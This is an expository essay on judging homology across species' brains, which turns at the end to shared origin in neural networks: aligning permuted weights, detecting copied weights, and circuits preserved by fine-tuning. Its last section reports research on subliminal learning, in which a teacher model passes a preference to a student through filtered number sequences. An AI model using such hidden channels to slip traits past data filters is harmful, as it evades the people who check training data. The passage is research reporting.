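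Researchers have divided the cingulate cortex in incompatible ways. In humans, monkeys and rabbits, anatomists divide its front two-thirds into an anterior part and, behind it, a middle part. In rats and mice, most researchers divide the same region into an upper strip, Cg1, and a lower strip, Cg2. Van Heukelum, Mars and colleagues (2020), in *Where is Cingulate Cortex?*, point out that the two borders are at right angles, so Cg1 and Cg2 each include some anterior and some middle cingulate cortex.

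Some researchers have nonetheless treated both rodent strips as the human anterior cingulate, others have treated both as the middle cingulate, and a third group has paired one strip with each region. None of these matches can be right. A reader who knows that human 32ac is not monkey 32 can look up the correct area, but if an experimenter has pooled results from all of Cg1, the reader cannot separate the anterior part from the middle part. In 2005, anatomists proposed a division of the rodent cingulate that matches the one in other mammals, but van Heukelum and colleagues found that few studies had used it. Some studies now use it, including *Whole-brain efferent projections of glutamatergic neurons in the cingulate cortex of mice* (2026).

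### Maps since 2023

Rapan and colleagues divided the macaque's prefrontal cortex into 35 areas, including four within Walker's area 10 and eight within his area 46. They first looked for borders by eye, as Brodmann had, and then tested each one. Software measured how densely cells filled the cortex at each depth and compared the measurements on either side of the proposed border. They accepted the border if the difference was statistically significant and stayed in the same place when they compared wider or narrower blocks of cortex. They also measured the density of receptors, the molecules through which neurons respond to chemical signals, and found that it differed between some of the new areas.

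These tests address part of Bailey and von Bonin's complaint, since another laboratory can repeat them. But testing borders that someone has already drawn cannot reveal the ones they missed, and it cannot show which human area corresponds to a given monkey area. The naming is also still not uniform, since Rapan and colleagues kept Walker's numbers 46 and 12 where Petrides and Pandya had used 9/46 and 47/12.

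Ruland, Sigl and colleagues (2025), in *Revised cytoarchitectonic mapping of the human premotor cortex identifies seven areas*, applied a similar approach to ten human brains and found seven areas in the premotor cortex, which Brodmann had labeled area 6. Brodmann considered area 6 completely homologous in guenons and humans. That may be true of the region as a whole, but it doesn't establish which part of a monkey's area 6 corresponds to which of the seven human areas.

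In *A revised perspective on the evolution of the lateral frontal cortex*, Amiez, Sallet and colleagues (2023) used the folds of the brain as evidence, which Brodmann distrusted. They compared the grooves on the side of the frontal lobe in macaques, baboons, chimpanzees and humans, using brain scans and information about cell structure. Anatomists traditionally counted 13 such grooves in humans but only two major ones and a few dimples in macaques and baboons. Amiez and colleagues argue that one of the two major grooves, the arcuate sulcus, is four grooves joined together, each with a human counterpart, and that the dimples correspond to other human grooves.

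They matched the grooves mainly by position relative to landmarks elsewhere in the brain and by how often the grooves occurred and joined up. For example, they matched the upper arm of the arcuate sulcus with a human groove that is separate from its neighbour in 54% of hemispheres. The equivalent groove is separate in 34% of hemispheres in chimpanzees, 3% in baboons and none in macaques. They take gradients like this as a sign of homology, which is reasonable but not conclusive, since lineages can change in the same direction independently.

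A small dimple, present in 74% of macaque hemispheres, marks the border between areas 45 and 9/46, and the inferior frontal sulcus marks the same border in humans. This supports Petrides and Pandya's scheme, but Petrides also worked on the study that found this, so it is not an independent check.

The exception was the front of the frontal pole, where humans and chimpanzees have grooves that macaques and baboons lack. The missing grooves leave anatomists with fewer landmarks for matching area 10, a label Walker moved to the macaque's frontal pole, but they do not prove that the area is missing. Humans may also have a region with no anatomical equivalent in other primates. *The prefrontal operculum, a human-specific hub for the cognitive control of speech* (2025) proposes one, a flap of prefrontal cortex that covers the front of the insula. In other primates the front of the insula lies further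 back than the prefrontal cortex, so no such flap covers it.

Some atlases now record how well a region's name applies across species, which Brodmann's maps did not. *A hierarchical framework for cortical and subcortical gray-matter parcellation* (2026) sets out common regions for the mouse, marmoset, macaque and human, and grades the local name for each region in each species. A grade of 3 means the same or a directly equivalent term, 2 means a recognised anatomical equivalent, and 1 means only a functional analogue, where the evidence concerns role and not anatomy. The front of the insula, for instance, scores 3 in macaques and humans and 2 in mice and marmosets.

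### Disagreements about what counts as "dysgranular"

All of these comparisons require anatomists to describe what they see in the same way, and they often do not. In *Quantitative Demonstration of Comparable Architectonic Areas*, Mackey and Petrides (2010) give the example of the human posterior orbital gyrus, a fold at the back of the frontal lobe's underside, whose cortex different teams have called agranular, dysgranular and granular.

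Anatomists generally agree that area 13 of the macaque is dysgranular, so they look for dysgranular cortex in a similar part of the human brain. Because they disagree about which human cortex counts as dysgranular, their maps place human area 13 in different spots, sometimes several centimetres apart.

Anatomists don't entirely agree on the terms in macaques either. Petrides and Pandya separated area 9 from area 9/46 because area 9 lacks a well-developed layer IV, but Rapan and colleagues list all three of their subdivisions of area 9 as granular. The two groups may have seen much the same cells and drawn the line between "granular" and "dysgranular" in different places. *Cyto-, myelo- and chemoarchitecture of the prefrontal cortex of the Cebus monkey*, a study of capuchins, attributes earlier disagreements over borders to the subjectivity of judging cell structure by eye, and combines several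 kinds of stain to reduce that subjectivity.

Mackey and Petrides tried to replace verbal descriptions with measurements. They used software to sort cells by size in sections from 16 human and seven macaque hemispheres, then measured the density of small cells in layer IV and larger cells in the upper part of layer V, using more than 73,000 profiles through the cortex. The density rankings of the areas were almost identical in the two species, with correlations of 0.976 for layer IV and 0.988 for layer V. In both species, layer IV became denser towards the front and layer V became less dense towards the side. This looks like the gradual change that Bailey and von Bonin described, but with measurable steps. All the neighbouring human areas differed significantly in at least one of the two layers, while three pairs of neighbouring macaque areas did not.

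The correlations are less impressive than they look. Mackey and Petrides used the standard macaque map as a template and gave human areas the same labels where the measured layers were similar, which guaranteed some agreement between the rankings. They also standardised the measurements within each hemisphere, so areas that match in relative density may still differ in absolute density. Software counted the cells, but people had traced the layers by hand.

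## Comparing brain areas by connections, activity and genes

Besides comparing cell structure, researchers can judge whether two areas correspond by comparing what they connect to, when they are active and which genes their cells use. None of these additional comparisons requires the areas to have the same number or name, but researchers still need something they already accept as common to both brains, such as a few secure landmarks or a set of shared genes.

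### Degrees of homology

Arbib and Bota (2003), in *Language evolution*, proposed measuring homology by degrees instead of asking whether two areas are homologous or not. They wanted to find the macaque counterparts of human language areas, and the available macaque maps disagreed about both the names and the borders of the relevant cortex. Their NeuroHomology Database scores a pair of areas from different species on eight criteria: relative position, cell types, chemistry, incoming connections, outgoing connections, myelin (the insulation around nerve fibres), function and superficial appearance. The software gives each criterion an index of similarity, s, and combines the eight into an overall degree:

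D = f(s₁, s₂, …, s₈)

Some of the indices depend on other degrees of similarity that the software also calculates. It treats two areas' connections as similar if they connect to similar areas, and it scores position by the neighbours the two areas share, so both indices require a figure for how similar those other areas are. If the database has no such figure, the software starts from an estimate that uses the evolutionary tree of the species. Users can also set the values for function, myelin and appearance, so two people can get different degrees for the same pair.

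One pair that Arbib and Bota discuss is human area 44, part of Broca's region, and F5, an area of the macaque's premotor cortex next to the lower arm of the arcuate sulcus. They cite three of the eight criteria for matching them. The two areas have similar cell structure, and their positions are similar if the arcuate sulcus corresponds to the human precentral sulcus. Their functions are also similar. Both areas represent hand and mouth actions, and area 44 is strongly active when people keep changing their finger grip. F5 contains mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches someone else perform it, and the upper part of area 44 is active when people watch actions.

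However, this evidence comes from different parts of F5. The cortex that looks most like human area 44 under the microscope is inside the groove, where Petrides and Pandya placed the macaque's area 44. The mirror neurons are on the surface behind the groove. A high score for F5 as a whole would therefore combine evidence about the cells in one part with evidence about a function of another.

Puelles and Medina objected in 2002 to the idea of degrees of homology, arguing that similarity comes in degrees but homology, which they equated with sameness, does not. Puelles and Garcia-Calero (2026) defend the same position in *Field Homology in the Brain of Vertebrates*. They point out that an elephant's nose and a whale's nose are homologous, however little they look alike. Their example from the brain is the pretectum, a region that might develop into three more cell clusters in mammals than in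 birds. The extra clusters would make the adult regions less similar, but Puelles and Garcia-Calero hold that the pretectum as a whole is still fully homologous in the two groups, because it grows from the same place in the embryo's neural tube under the control of similar genes.

Arbib and Bota replied that "sameness" is the wrong word when two species have changed a lot since their common ancestor. One ancestral organ might have become two in one species and three in another, so none of the five has an exact counterpart. A monkey region for hand movements might correspond to human regions for both hand movements and speech.

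Puelles and Medina seem to be right about the concept. Arbib and Bota's example shows that several parts can correspond to several others, which is different from one part being 70% homologous to another. Brodmann handled this by matching the marmoset's single postcentral area with areas 1, 2 and 3 taken together. A single score is also ambiguous, because a middling value could mean either that the evidence for common descent is weak or that common descent is clear but the areas have since diverged.

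But experimenters still have to ask how alike two areas are, which Arbib and Bota's scores measure. As Arbib and Bota point out, even proof that two areas descend from one ancestral area would not guarantee that they are alike in any other respect. The developmental test also has a weakness, as Puelles and Garcia-Calero acknowledge, because nobody knows how often similar development has itself evolved separately.

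### Connectivity fingerprints

Each cortical area has its own pattern of connections with the rest of the brain, and researchers call this pattern a connectivity fingerprint. They use it to match areas across species as follows:

1. They choose reference regions or fibre tracts that they already accept as homologous in the two species.
2. They measure how strongly the area they are studying connects to each reference. In living brains they do this with MRI scans. Diffusion MRI estimates the routes of nerve fibres from the movement of water, and functional MRI shows which regions become more and less active together.
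3. They write the results as a list of numbers, always in the same order. This list is the fingerprint.
4. They make a fingerprint for every candidate area in the other species and find the closest one.
5. They check how close it is, since one candidate will always be the closest even if none of them corresponds.

Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas*, used 18 large fibre tracts as references for humans, chimpanzees and macaques. They compared fingerprints by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of proportions. Its basic form is:

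D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is tract i's share of the connections at a point on the human cortex, and qᵢ is its share at a point on the other species' cortex. Suppose there are only three tracts, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at the human point. A macaque point with shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a divergence of about 0.02 from it, using natural logarithms. One with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 has a divergence of about 0.90, so the first point is a much better match. Bryant and colleagues found the lowest divergence between each human point and any point on the other species' cortex, which let them map where the human brain has no close match.

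The references in step 1 serve the same purpose as areas 4 and 17 did for Brodmann, and a mistake about them would affect every match that relies on them. Diffusion MRI also introduces errors. Sereno and Tootell (2005), in *From monkeys to humans*, describe a "freeway ramp" problem, in which fibres join and leave large bundles but the scans cannot tell them apart while they run together. A scan may therefore show the bundle correctly but get the destination of particular fibres wrong.

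### A human area without a match

In *Comparison of human ventral frontal cortex areas for cognitive control and language*, Neubert, Mars and colleagues (2014) applied this approach to the ventrolateral frontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe. They identified 12 areas there in humans, and compared how areas in 25 humans and 25 macaques interacted with the rest of the brain. Eleven of the human areas had macaque counterparts that interacted with similar circuits. The twelfth, in the lateral part of the frontal pole, "does not seem to have an equivalent in the monkey at all", Neubert told the science news site EarthSky.

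The 11 matches were not perfect either. In humans, the whole back part of the region interacted with areas that process sound, while in macaques different parts of the frontal lobe did. A human area can therefore have a recognisable counterpart in macaques even if its links with hearing, which presumably matter for speech, have changed.

Later fingerprint studies partly support these results. *Connectivity reveals relationship of brain areas for reward-guided learning and decision making*, by the same group, compared 38 humans with 25 macaques and also found one human frontal area without a macaque counterpart. *Connectivity Reveals the Relationships between Human Brain Areas Associated with High-Level Linguistic Processing and Macaque Brain Areas* used diffusion MRI and found that human areas 44 and 45 best matched macaque areas 44 and 45. This agrees with the matches that Petrides and Pandya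 made using a different kind of evidence, microscopy.

The lack of a match for the frontal pole is harder to interpret. The human area may be new, or it may descend from an area that macaques also have but whose connections have changed too much for the method to recognise. Bryant and colleagues found such a change near the human frontal eye field, a region that helps control eye movements. A tract linking the frontal and parietal lobes is strong there in humans but weak in chimpanzees and macaques, both at the best-matching points and in the areas that anatomists regard as those species' frontal eye fields. A fingerprint can therefore fail to match even when anatomists think the area has a counterpart.

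Bryant and colleagues found that humans differed most from chimpanzees and macaques in the middle temporal gyrus, on the side of the temporal lobe, and not in the prefrontal cortex. The arcuate fascicle, a tract important for language, reaches this gyrus strongly in humans but not in the other two species. The tract also reaches the front of the ventral frontal cortex in humans, less strongly in chimpanzees, and not at all in macaques. Bryant and colleagues suggest that the tract spread first within the frontal lobe, in the ancestors of apes and humans, and later within the temporal lobe, in the human lineage. This order is plausible, but a comparison of only three species gives it little support.

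Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026), in *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, looked for macaque counterparts of the human anterior lateral prefrontal cortex, which also has no close match by connections. This region helps people predict how well they will do at a task. The researchers gave four macaques a choice between two tasks, both of which involved judging which way dots were moving. In one, the motion was sometimes hard to see, but a correct answer always earned juice. In the other, the motion was easy to see, but a correct answer only sometimes earned juice, and the monkey could tell how likely this was from the number of dots. To choose well, the monkey had to compare its chance of answering correctly in the first task with the chance of a reward in the second.

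In brain scans, activity in area 45a tracked the monkey's chance of success, and activity in area 47/12o tracked the chance of a reward. Miyamoto and colleagues then disrupted each area with focused ultrasound. Disrupting 45a mainly altered how the monkeys used the estimate of success, and disrupting 47/12o mainly altered how they used the estimate of reward. In humans, both probabilities affected activity in the anterior lateral prefrontal cortex, and no area tracked only the chance of a reward. The connections of the human region also resembled those of the two macaque areas combined.

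If this is right, earlier studies may have found no match partly because they compared areas one at a time. But two areas together have more ways to resemble a third than either alone, so a better match is less surprising than it sounds. A simple merger is also unlikely, because humans also seem to have counterparts of areas 45a and 47/12o. Miyamoto and colleagues describe similar roles in the two species but different mechanisms, with two competing areas in macaques and one combined process in humans. They suggest a common origin, but their results are better evidence for the shared role.

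### Activity during the same film

In 2012, Mantini and colleagues reported a way to match human and macaque brain areas without assuming where the counterparts should be. They scanned humans and macaques watching the same film, then looked for human areas whose activity rose and fell in a similar pattern to that of a given macaque area. If two areas respond to the same things, such as faces or movement, their activity should rise and fall at the same moments in the film.

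Some macaque areas matched human areas where anatomists would expect. Others matched human areas in quite different places, which suggested that some functions had moved during evolution. Methods that stretch a macaque brain map to fit a human one would have missed this, because they start by aligning areas that are assumed to be homologous.

This method detects only a similarity of role, and only for the film used. Two areas may be active at the same moments for different reasons. Sereno and Tootell also note that attention affects scans of higher visual areas more than scans of the primary visual cortex, so a difference between species could arise because the monkeys and humans were paying attention to different parts of the scene.

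Braunlich, Duyck and colleagues (2026), in *Translating functional brain activity between humans and monkeys*, addressed part of this problem by using several films as well as still pictures and tasks. They also compared patterns of activity across many points at once instead of one time course at a time. The order of the visual areas, from those that process simple features to those that process complex ones, was broadly the same in both species. However, higher areas in macaques resembled lower areas in humans more than this order would predict, especially during films. An area may therefore keep its place in the order while its activity comes to resemble that of an area at a different stage.

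Braunlich and colleagues also identified possible macaque precursors of human regions for reading and for understanding other people's thoughts. Macaques cannot read, so calling an area a precursor cannot mean that it has the same role as the human region. At most, the human region may have developed from an area like the macaque's, with some of that area's abilities now used for something new.

### Shared genes

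Fingerprints are harder to use for comparing humans with mice, because researchers agree on few homologous cortical areas to use as references. Beauchamp, Yee and colleagues used genes instead in *Whole-brain comparison of rodent and human brains using spatial transcriptomics* (2022). Mice and humans still share many genes from their last common ancestor, which lived about 80 million years ago, and brain atlases record how active these genes are in each region. Beauchamp and colleagues calculated how closely the activity of 2,835 shared genes in each of 67 mouse regions correlated with the activity of the same genes in each of 88 human regions.

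This was enough to match large divisions of the brain, such as cortex with cortex and cerebellum with cerebellum, but it barely distinguished one cortical area from another. The human precentral gyrus, which contains the primary motor cortex, and the cuneus, which is part of the visual cortex, had almost identical patterns of similarity to the mouse brain (correlation 0.975).

Beauchamp and colleagues then trained a small neural network to identify a mouse region from its gene activity. The network learned to give more weight to genes whose activity differs between regions. They removed its final layer, which predicts the region, and used the output of the remaining layers to compare the two species. Because each training run gave somewhat different results, they repeated the process 500 times.

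The matches became more precise for most cortical areas. To check whether they were also correct, Beauchamp and colleagues used 36 pairs of regions that they considered established homologues. In 30 of the pairs, the expected human region ranked at least as high as before in 80% or more of the runs. But some expected matches still ranked poorly, such as the one for the mouse's visual areas, which came about 18th on average. They had also chosen the pairs by finding regions with shared names in the two atlases, so they were partly testing their method against the labels. One of the names was the mouse's "anterior cingulate area", a region that researchers divide differently in rodents and humans.

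They concluded that areas for sensation and movement are more alike in mice and humans than supramodal areas, which combine several kinds of information. This is plausible because other evidence suggests that the common ancestor of all mammals had basic sensory and motor areas. However, the difference across the 19 mouse cortical areas was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The difference became highly significant when they treated the 500 training runs as separate observations, but the runs weren't independent because they all used the same brain data.

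Genes with a common ancestor do not show that the regions using them also have a common ancestor, because cells that do similar work may use many of the same genes wherever they are. A region in one species may also match more than one region in another. The mouse's caudoputamen, a movement-related structure below the cortex, was equally similar to the human caudate and putamen, so a method that had to choose one match would have missed the other.

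### Why a one-to-one map may not exist

Sereno and Tootell explain why such cases may be common. Cortical areas can duplicate, fuse or reorganise during evolution. If an area has duplicated in one lineage but not another, the two brains have different numbers of areas, so their areas can't all be matched one to one.

Some researchers try to make such maps by using software to stretch a macaque's cortex until it fits a human's. But larger brains have extra grooves, so software that lines up the shared ones puts much of the cortex in the wrong place. Researchers can improve the fit by pinning a few known areas to their human positions and letting the rest spread out between them. However, the software will still pair up all the cortex between those areas, even if it includes an area that only one species has.

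Body size also confuses comparisons, because larger species within a group of mammals tend to have larger brains with more folds. Baboons are closely related to macaques but much bigger, and they have several extra frontal grooves that make their brains look more human. This weakens Amiez and colleagues' evidence from grooves, because the trend they found from macaques to humans also follows brain size.

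Homoplasy can also occur within a homologous area. Sereno and Tootell give the example of layer 4A, a thin sublayer of the primary visual cortex. When stained for the enzyme cytochrome oxidase, it is dark in almost all monkeys, whether American, African or Asian, but light in apes and humans. It is also light in the owl monkey, a South American species.

If the common ancestor of monkeys, apes and humans had a dark layer 4A, the present pattern requires only two changes, one in the lineage of apes and humans and one in the owl monkey's. If the ancestor had a light layer, the dark one would have had to evolve separately in several groups of monkeys. The first explanation is simpler, so the light layer probably evolved independently in owl monkeys and humans, which makes it a case of homoplasy. Yet nobody doubts that the primary visual cortex as a whole is homologous in the two species.

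Researchers have also misjudged what some features do. Macaques have ocular dominance columns in their primary visual cortex, bands of cells that respond mainly to one eye. Scientists once thought these columns were needed for judging depth with two eyes, but squirrel monkeys apparently judge depth well even though their columns are poorly organised. Anyone who inferred this ability from the columns would have wrongly concluded that squirrel monkeys lacked it.

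Sereno and Tootell observe that neuroscientists usually care less than taxonomists about whether species inherited a feature or evolved it separately. Either way, its presence in many species suggests that it does something useful. This reasoning works for studying what the feature is for, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest of the machinery is the same across species. Studies of much smaller nervous systems show how different it can be.

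### Similar behaviour from different circuits

A cortical area contains too many neurons for anyone to trace every step of how it works. Some sea slug neurons are so large and distinctive that researchers can find the same cell in every member of a species, and often its counterpart in another species. Sakurai, Katz and colleagues compared two species, *Melibe leonina* and *Dendronotus iris*, that both swim by bending their bodies from side to side.

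In *Melibe*, two pairs of neurons, Si1 and Si2, help generate the swimming rhythm. The cells on each side inhibit those on the other, so the two sides take turns. In 2011 Sakurai, Katz and colleagues reported that *Dendronotus* has both pairs too, but only Si2 has a similar role. Si1 does not inhibit the cells on the other side and is not part of the rhythm-generating circuit. The two species swim with similar movements, but their homologous neurons are wired differently. Even if silencing Si1 stopped *Melibe* from swimming, it might not stop *Dendronotus*.

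In 2017 Sakurai and Katz rewired the *Dendronotus* circuit. They used the drug curare to block some of its connections, which stopped the rhythm. They then used a computer to inject currents into the neurons, imitating connections like those in *Melibe*, and the rhythm returned. The *Dendronotus* neurons could therefore produce the rhythm with either kind of wiring, so an observer could not infer an animal's wiring from the rhythm alone.

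Circuits with the same basic wiring plan can also differ in their details. Prinz, Bucher and Marder showed this in 2004 with a three-cell computer model of the circuit that drives rhythmic movements in part of a lobster's or crab's stomach. They varied the strengths of the connections and the electrical properties of the cells, and simulated more than 20 million combinations. About 2% of these, or several hundred thousand, produced a rhythm that met all their criteria for resembling the real one. Some of these versions had almost identical rhythms even though their connection strengths and cell properties were very different.

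Whether two of these model circuits share a mechanism depends on the level of detail. They work in the same way if the mechanism is described as three cells that inhibit one another in a certain order, but not if the description includes the strength of each connection and the currents in each cell. The finer description matters for predicting the effect of a drug that weakens one kind of current. The drug might stop one circuit and barely affect another, even though their normal rhythms would not reveal the difference.

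## Common origin in trained networks

Copying is the closest thing neural networks have to descent. A developer can download a model's weights and train them further, so each component of the new model starts as an exact copy of a component in the old one. Many comparisons, however, are between models that started from separate random weights, with no such copying.

### Why "layer 5, head 1" means little in another model

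Researchers identify an attention head by its layer and its number within the layer. The notation resembles a Brodmann number but is less informative, because Brodmann chose his numbers after comparing cells and neighbouring areas, while a head's number shows only where the software stores its weights. As Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, there is no reason to expect head 1 of a given layer to do the same job in two models, even if they have the same architecture and training data.

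The number is arbitrary because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and the order of a sum doesn't matter:

attention output = head₁(X) + head₂(X) + … + headₙ(X)

Here X stands for the vectors of all the tokens, and n is the number of heads. Swapping heads 1 and 7, along with all their weights, only reorders the terms of the sum, so the model behaves exactly as before. This is called a permutation symmetry. A layer with 12 heads has 12! = 479,001,600 equivalent orderings, and a model with 12 such layers has about 10¹⁰⁴.

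The layer number carries some information because layers run in sequence. An induction head that relies on information about the previous token from another head has to be in a later layer than that head, but its number within the layer could be anything.

The units of a feed-forward layer have the same symmetry. For example, a network might have one input, x, and two units. Each unit multiplies x by its incoming weight and replaces any negative result with zero. The network then multiplies each unit's value by its outgoing weight and adds the two products.

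| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output for x = 4 | Output for x = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Incoming 1, outgoing 3 | Incoming −1, outgoing 2 | 12 | 8 |
| B | Incoming −1, outgoing 2 | Incoming 1, outgoing 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Average of A and B | Incoming 0, outgoing 2.5 | Incoming 0, outgoing 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

A and B give the same output for every x, but unit 1 responds to positive inputs in A and negative inputs in B. Someone who compared the units by number would conclude that the networks work differently. Averaging their weights produces a network that always outputs zero. Swapping B's units first makes the two networks identical, so averaging them changes nothing. The swap has to include both the incoming and outgoing weights, because swapping only A's incoming weights would change its output for x = 4 from 12 to 8.

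### Searching for the right order

If two networks differ only in the order of their units, it should be possible to find the reordering that lines them up. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, tried this with networks trained from different random weights. A reordering P of the units in layer l changes the weights W and the biases b (constants that each unit adds to its input) as follows:

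Wₗ′ = PWₗ,  bₗ′ = Pbₗ,  Wₗ₊₁′ = Wₗ₊₁Pᵀ

The last equation rearranges the next layer's weights to match, like the outgoing weights in the example. Nobody could try every ordering, because a network with three layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ of them, while the observable universe has at most about 10⁸² atoms.

The fastest method in *Git Re-Basin* uses only the weights:

1. Start with both networks in their original order.
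2. Pick a layer and leave the order of all the others fixed.
3. Score how well each unit of network A matches each unit of network B by their incoming and outgoing weights, and find the best one-to-one pairing.
4. Reorder B's units to match, then go on to another layer, and repeat until nothing changes.

This takes seconds or minutes but may not find the best ordering. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried pairing units that were active on the same inputs, and they tried a much slower method that searched for the ordering that made a blend of the two networks perform best.

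They judged each alignment by blending the weights in different proportions, from all A to all B. The "loss barrier" is the highest error of any blend minus the average error of the two original networks. All three methods removed the barrier for networks that recognise handwritten digits. For networks trained on small colour photographs, the barrier disappeared if each layer had enough units. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it fell by 67%.

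The zero barriers are good evidence that separately trained networks can share a mechanism in fairly fine detail, but they don't show that all networks do. Barriers remained between narrow networks and between networks early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a case in which no reordering connects two sets of weights that both perform the task. The likeness therefore seems to depend on which solutions ordinary training finds, not just on the architecture. When a search finds no reordering that removes the barrier, researchers can't tell whether the networks differ or the search missed the right ordering.

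Transformers are harder to align. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) first finds the best match between the features inside every possible pair of heads, then uses the results to pair up whole heads. But heads can differ in more than their order. A head scores positions in the text by multiplying queries by keys, so one can transform its query weights and apply a compensating transformation to its key weights without changing any score. Two heads could do the same thing and have no individual weight in common. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore allows rotations of the token vectors as well as reorderings of heads and units.

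Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, tested several of these methods on Pythia, a family of open language models. For models with 160 million weights, the barrier was 6.28 without alignment, 6.04 after matching by weights, and 0.18 after adjusting both models' transformations to make the blends perform well. Every transformation leaves the original models' behaviour unchanged, so the last method isn't simply training a better model. But its success is less direct evidence that the models are alike than finding that their weights already match. The barrier was also considerably higher for OLMo-7B, a larger model from another family.

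### Detecting copied weights

Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, adjusts a model's weights but does not normally reorder its heads or units. Head 1 of layer 5 in the fine-tuned model therefore comes from head 1 of layer 5 in the base model. Because the order is arbitrary, finding the same order in two models is evidence that they share an origin. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) paired the most similar units of two models and checked whether the paired units came in the same order in both. If the models started from separate random weights, the two orders should be unrelated.

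Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the architecture of Llama-7B, an open language model from Meta. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them. One related model, Llemma, had been trained on an additional 750 billion tokens. They also trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random weights, and the test correctly found no sign of copying.

Comparing the models' outputs worked much less well. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did. Similar behaviour is therefore a poor guide to common origin, just as similar function is for the wings of birds and insects, which evolved separately.

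Unit order is better evidence of descent than most of the evidence anatomists have. Two networks may develop the same feature independently because it is useful, but the order of units does not affect what a network does, so the task cannot explain why two networks have the same order. However, comparing unit order cannot distinguish a model and its direct descendant from two descendants of the same model.

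Common origin can also apply to only some parts of a network. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by removing layers and units from Llama 3.1-8B and training what was left. Zhu and colleagues worked out which of the larger model's layers had probably survived, and found that the surviving units came from throughout each layer. Some components with a common origin therefore have different numbers in the two models. Only some of the layers in StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which combines attention with another type of layer, came from Mistral-7B. It is more useful to ask which parts of those two models have a common origin than whether the models do.

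### A circuit that survived fine-tuning

Copied parts could still change their function during fine-tuning, as homologous organs do in evolution. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for such changes in a circuit that tracks objects. They gave Llama-7B sentences that placed seven objects in seven lettered boxes, such as "The apple is in box F", then asked it to complete "Box F contains the".

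Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. One group appears to collect information about the structure of the text. Another uses this to detect the position of the correct object, a third passes that position to the end of the text, and the last attends to the object at that position and retrieves it. To check what the heads carried, they replaced the heads' activity with activity from a different text. When they did this to the position heads, the model tended to name the object at the position given by the other text.

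Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B: Vicuna, trained on conversations, and Goat and FLoat, both trained on arithmetic. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, so that only the circuit could respond to the particular text.

| Model | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
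| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 1% or less. The groups also had the same roles in all four models, but in Goat and FLoat the 72 heads did not account for the full performance. When Prakash and colleagues searched those two models separately, they found circuits of about 175 heads that contained most of the original circuit. Fine-tuning had apparently kept the old circuit and added to it.

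Prakash and colleagues next gave Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model the same text and replaced the output of certain heads in Llama-7B with the output of the same-numbered heads in the fine-tuned model. Replacing the output of the object-retrieving heads was enough to raise Llama-7B's accuracy to the level of Goat or FLoat. This shows that the heads' outputs still had compatible meanings after fine-tuning, and that most of the improvement came from the object-retrieving step.

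The same swap would make little sense between separately trained models, because their heads would be in different orders and would encode information differently. Researchers would first need to align the models or use a tool such as a crosscoder, which learns a common set of features for both. The evidence for fine-tuned models covers only one task and three models fine-tuned from the same base model. Prakash and colleagues note that more tasks and models are needed to establish whether fine-tuning usually preserves circuits.

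### Subliminal learning

Common origin may also affect what one model learns from another. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model could pass on a preference through data that seemed unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose cats more often than before. The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

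*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains how shared weights could cause this. Let θ be the weights the two models start with. The teacher's weights are θ + εd, where d is the direction of the change that gave it the preference and ε is the size of that change. If training on the numbers changes the student's weights by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by:

‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · d)

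The distance shrinks if δ is small and points even partly in the direction d. For example, if ε is 1 and δ has length 0.1, with a component of 0.03 in the direction d, the squared distance changes by 0.01 − 0.06 = −0.05. The student has moved towards the teacher and may acquire some of its preference. However, the formula does not show that training on numbers will produce a change in this direction. Cloud and colleagues proved that it does under certain conditions, including shared starting weights.

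Later studies disagree about how reliable the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tied it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The effect was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually faded when they changed the standing instructions the student had received during training. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got the effect when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be essential.

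Tang and colleagues also found that teacher and student did not need to share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. They counted how often a student preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every student in a comparison group trained on numbers from an unaltered model. For these successful runs, the table gives the typical increase in the probability of naming the animal.

| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median increase (percentage points) |
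|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the same trained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not training data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: training data, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

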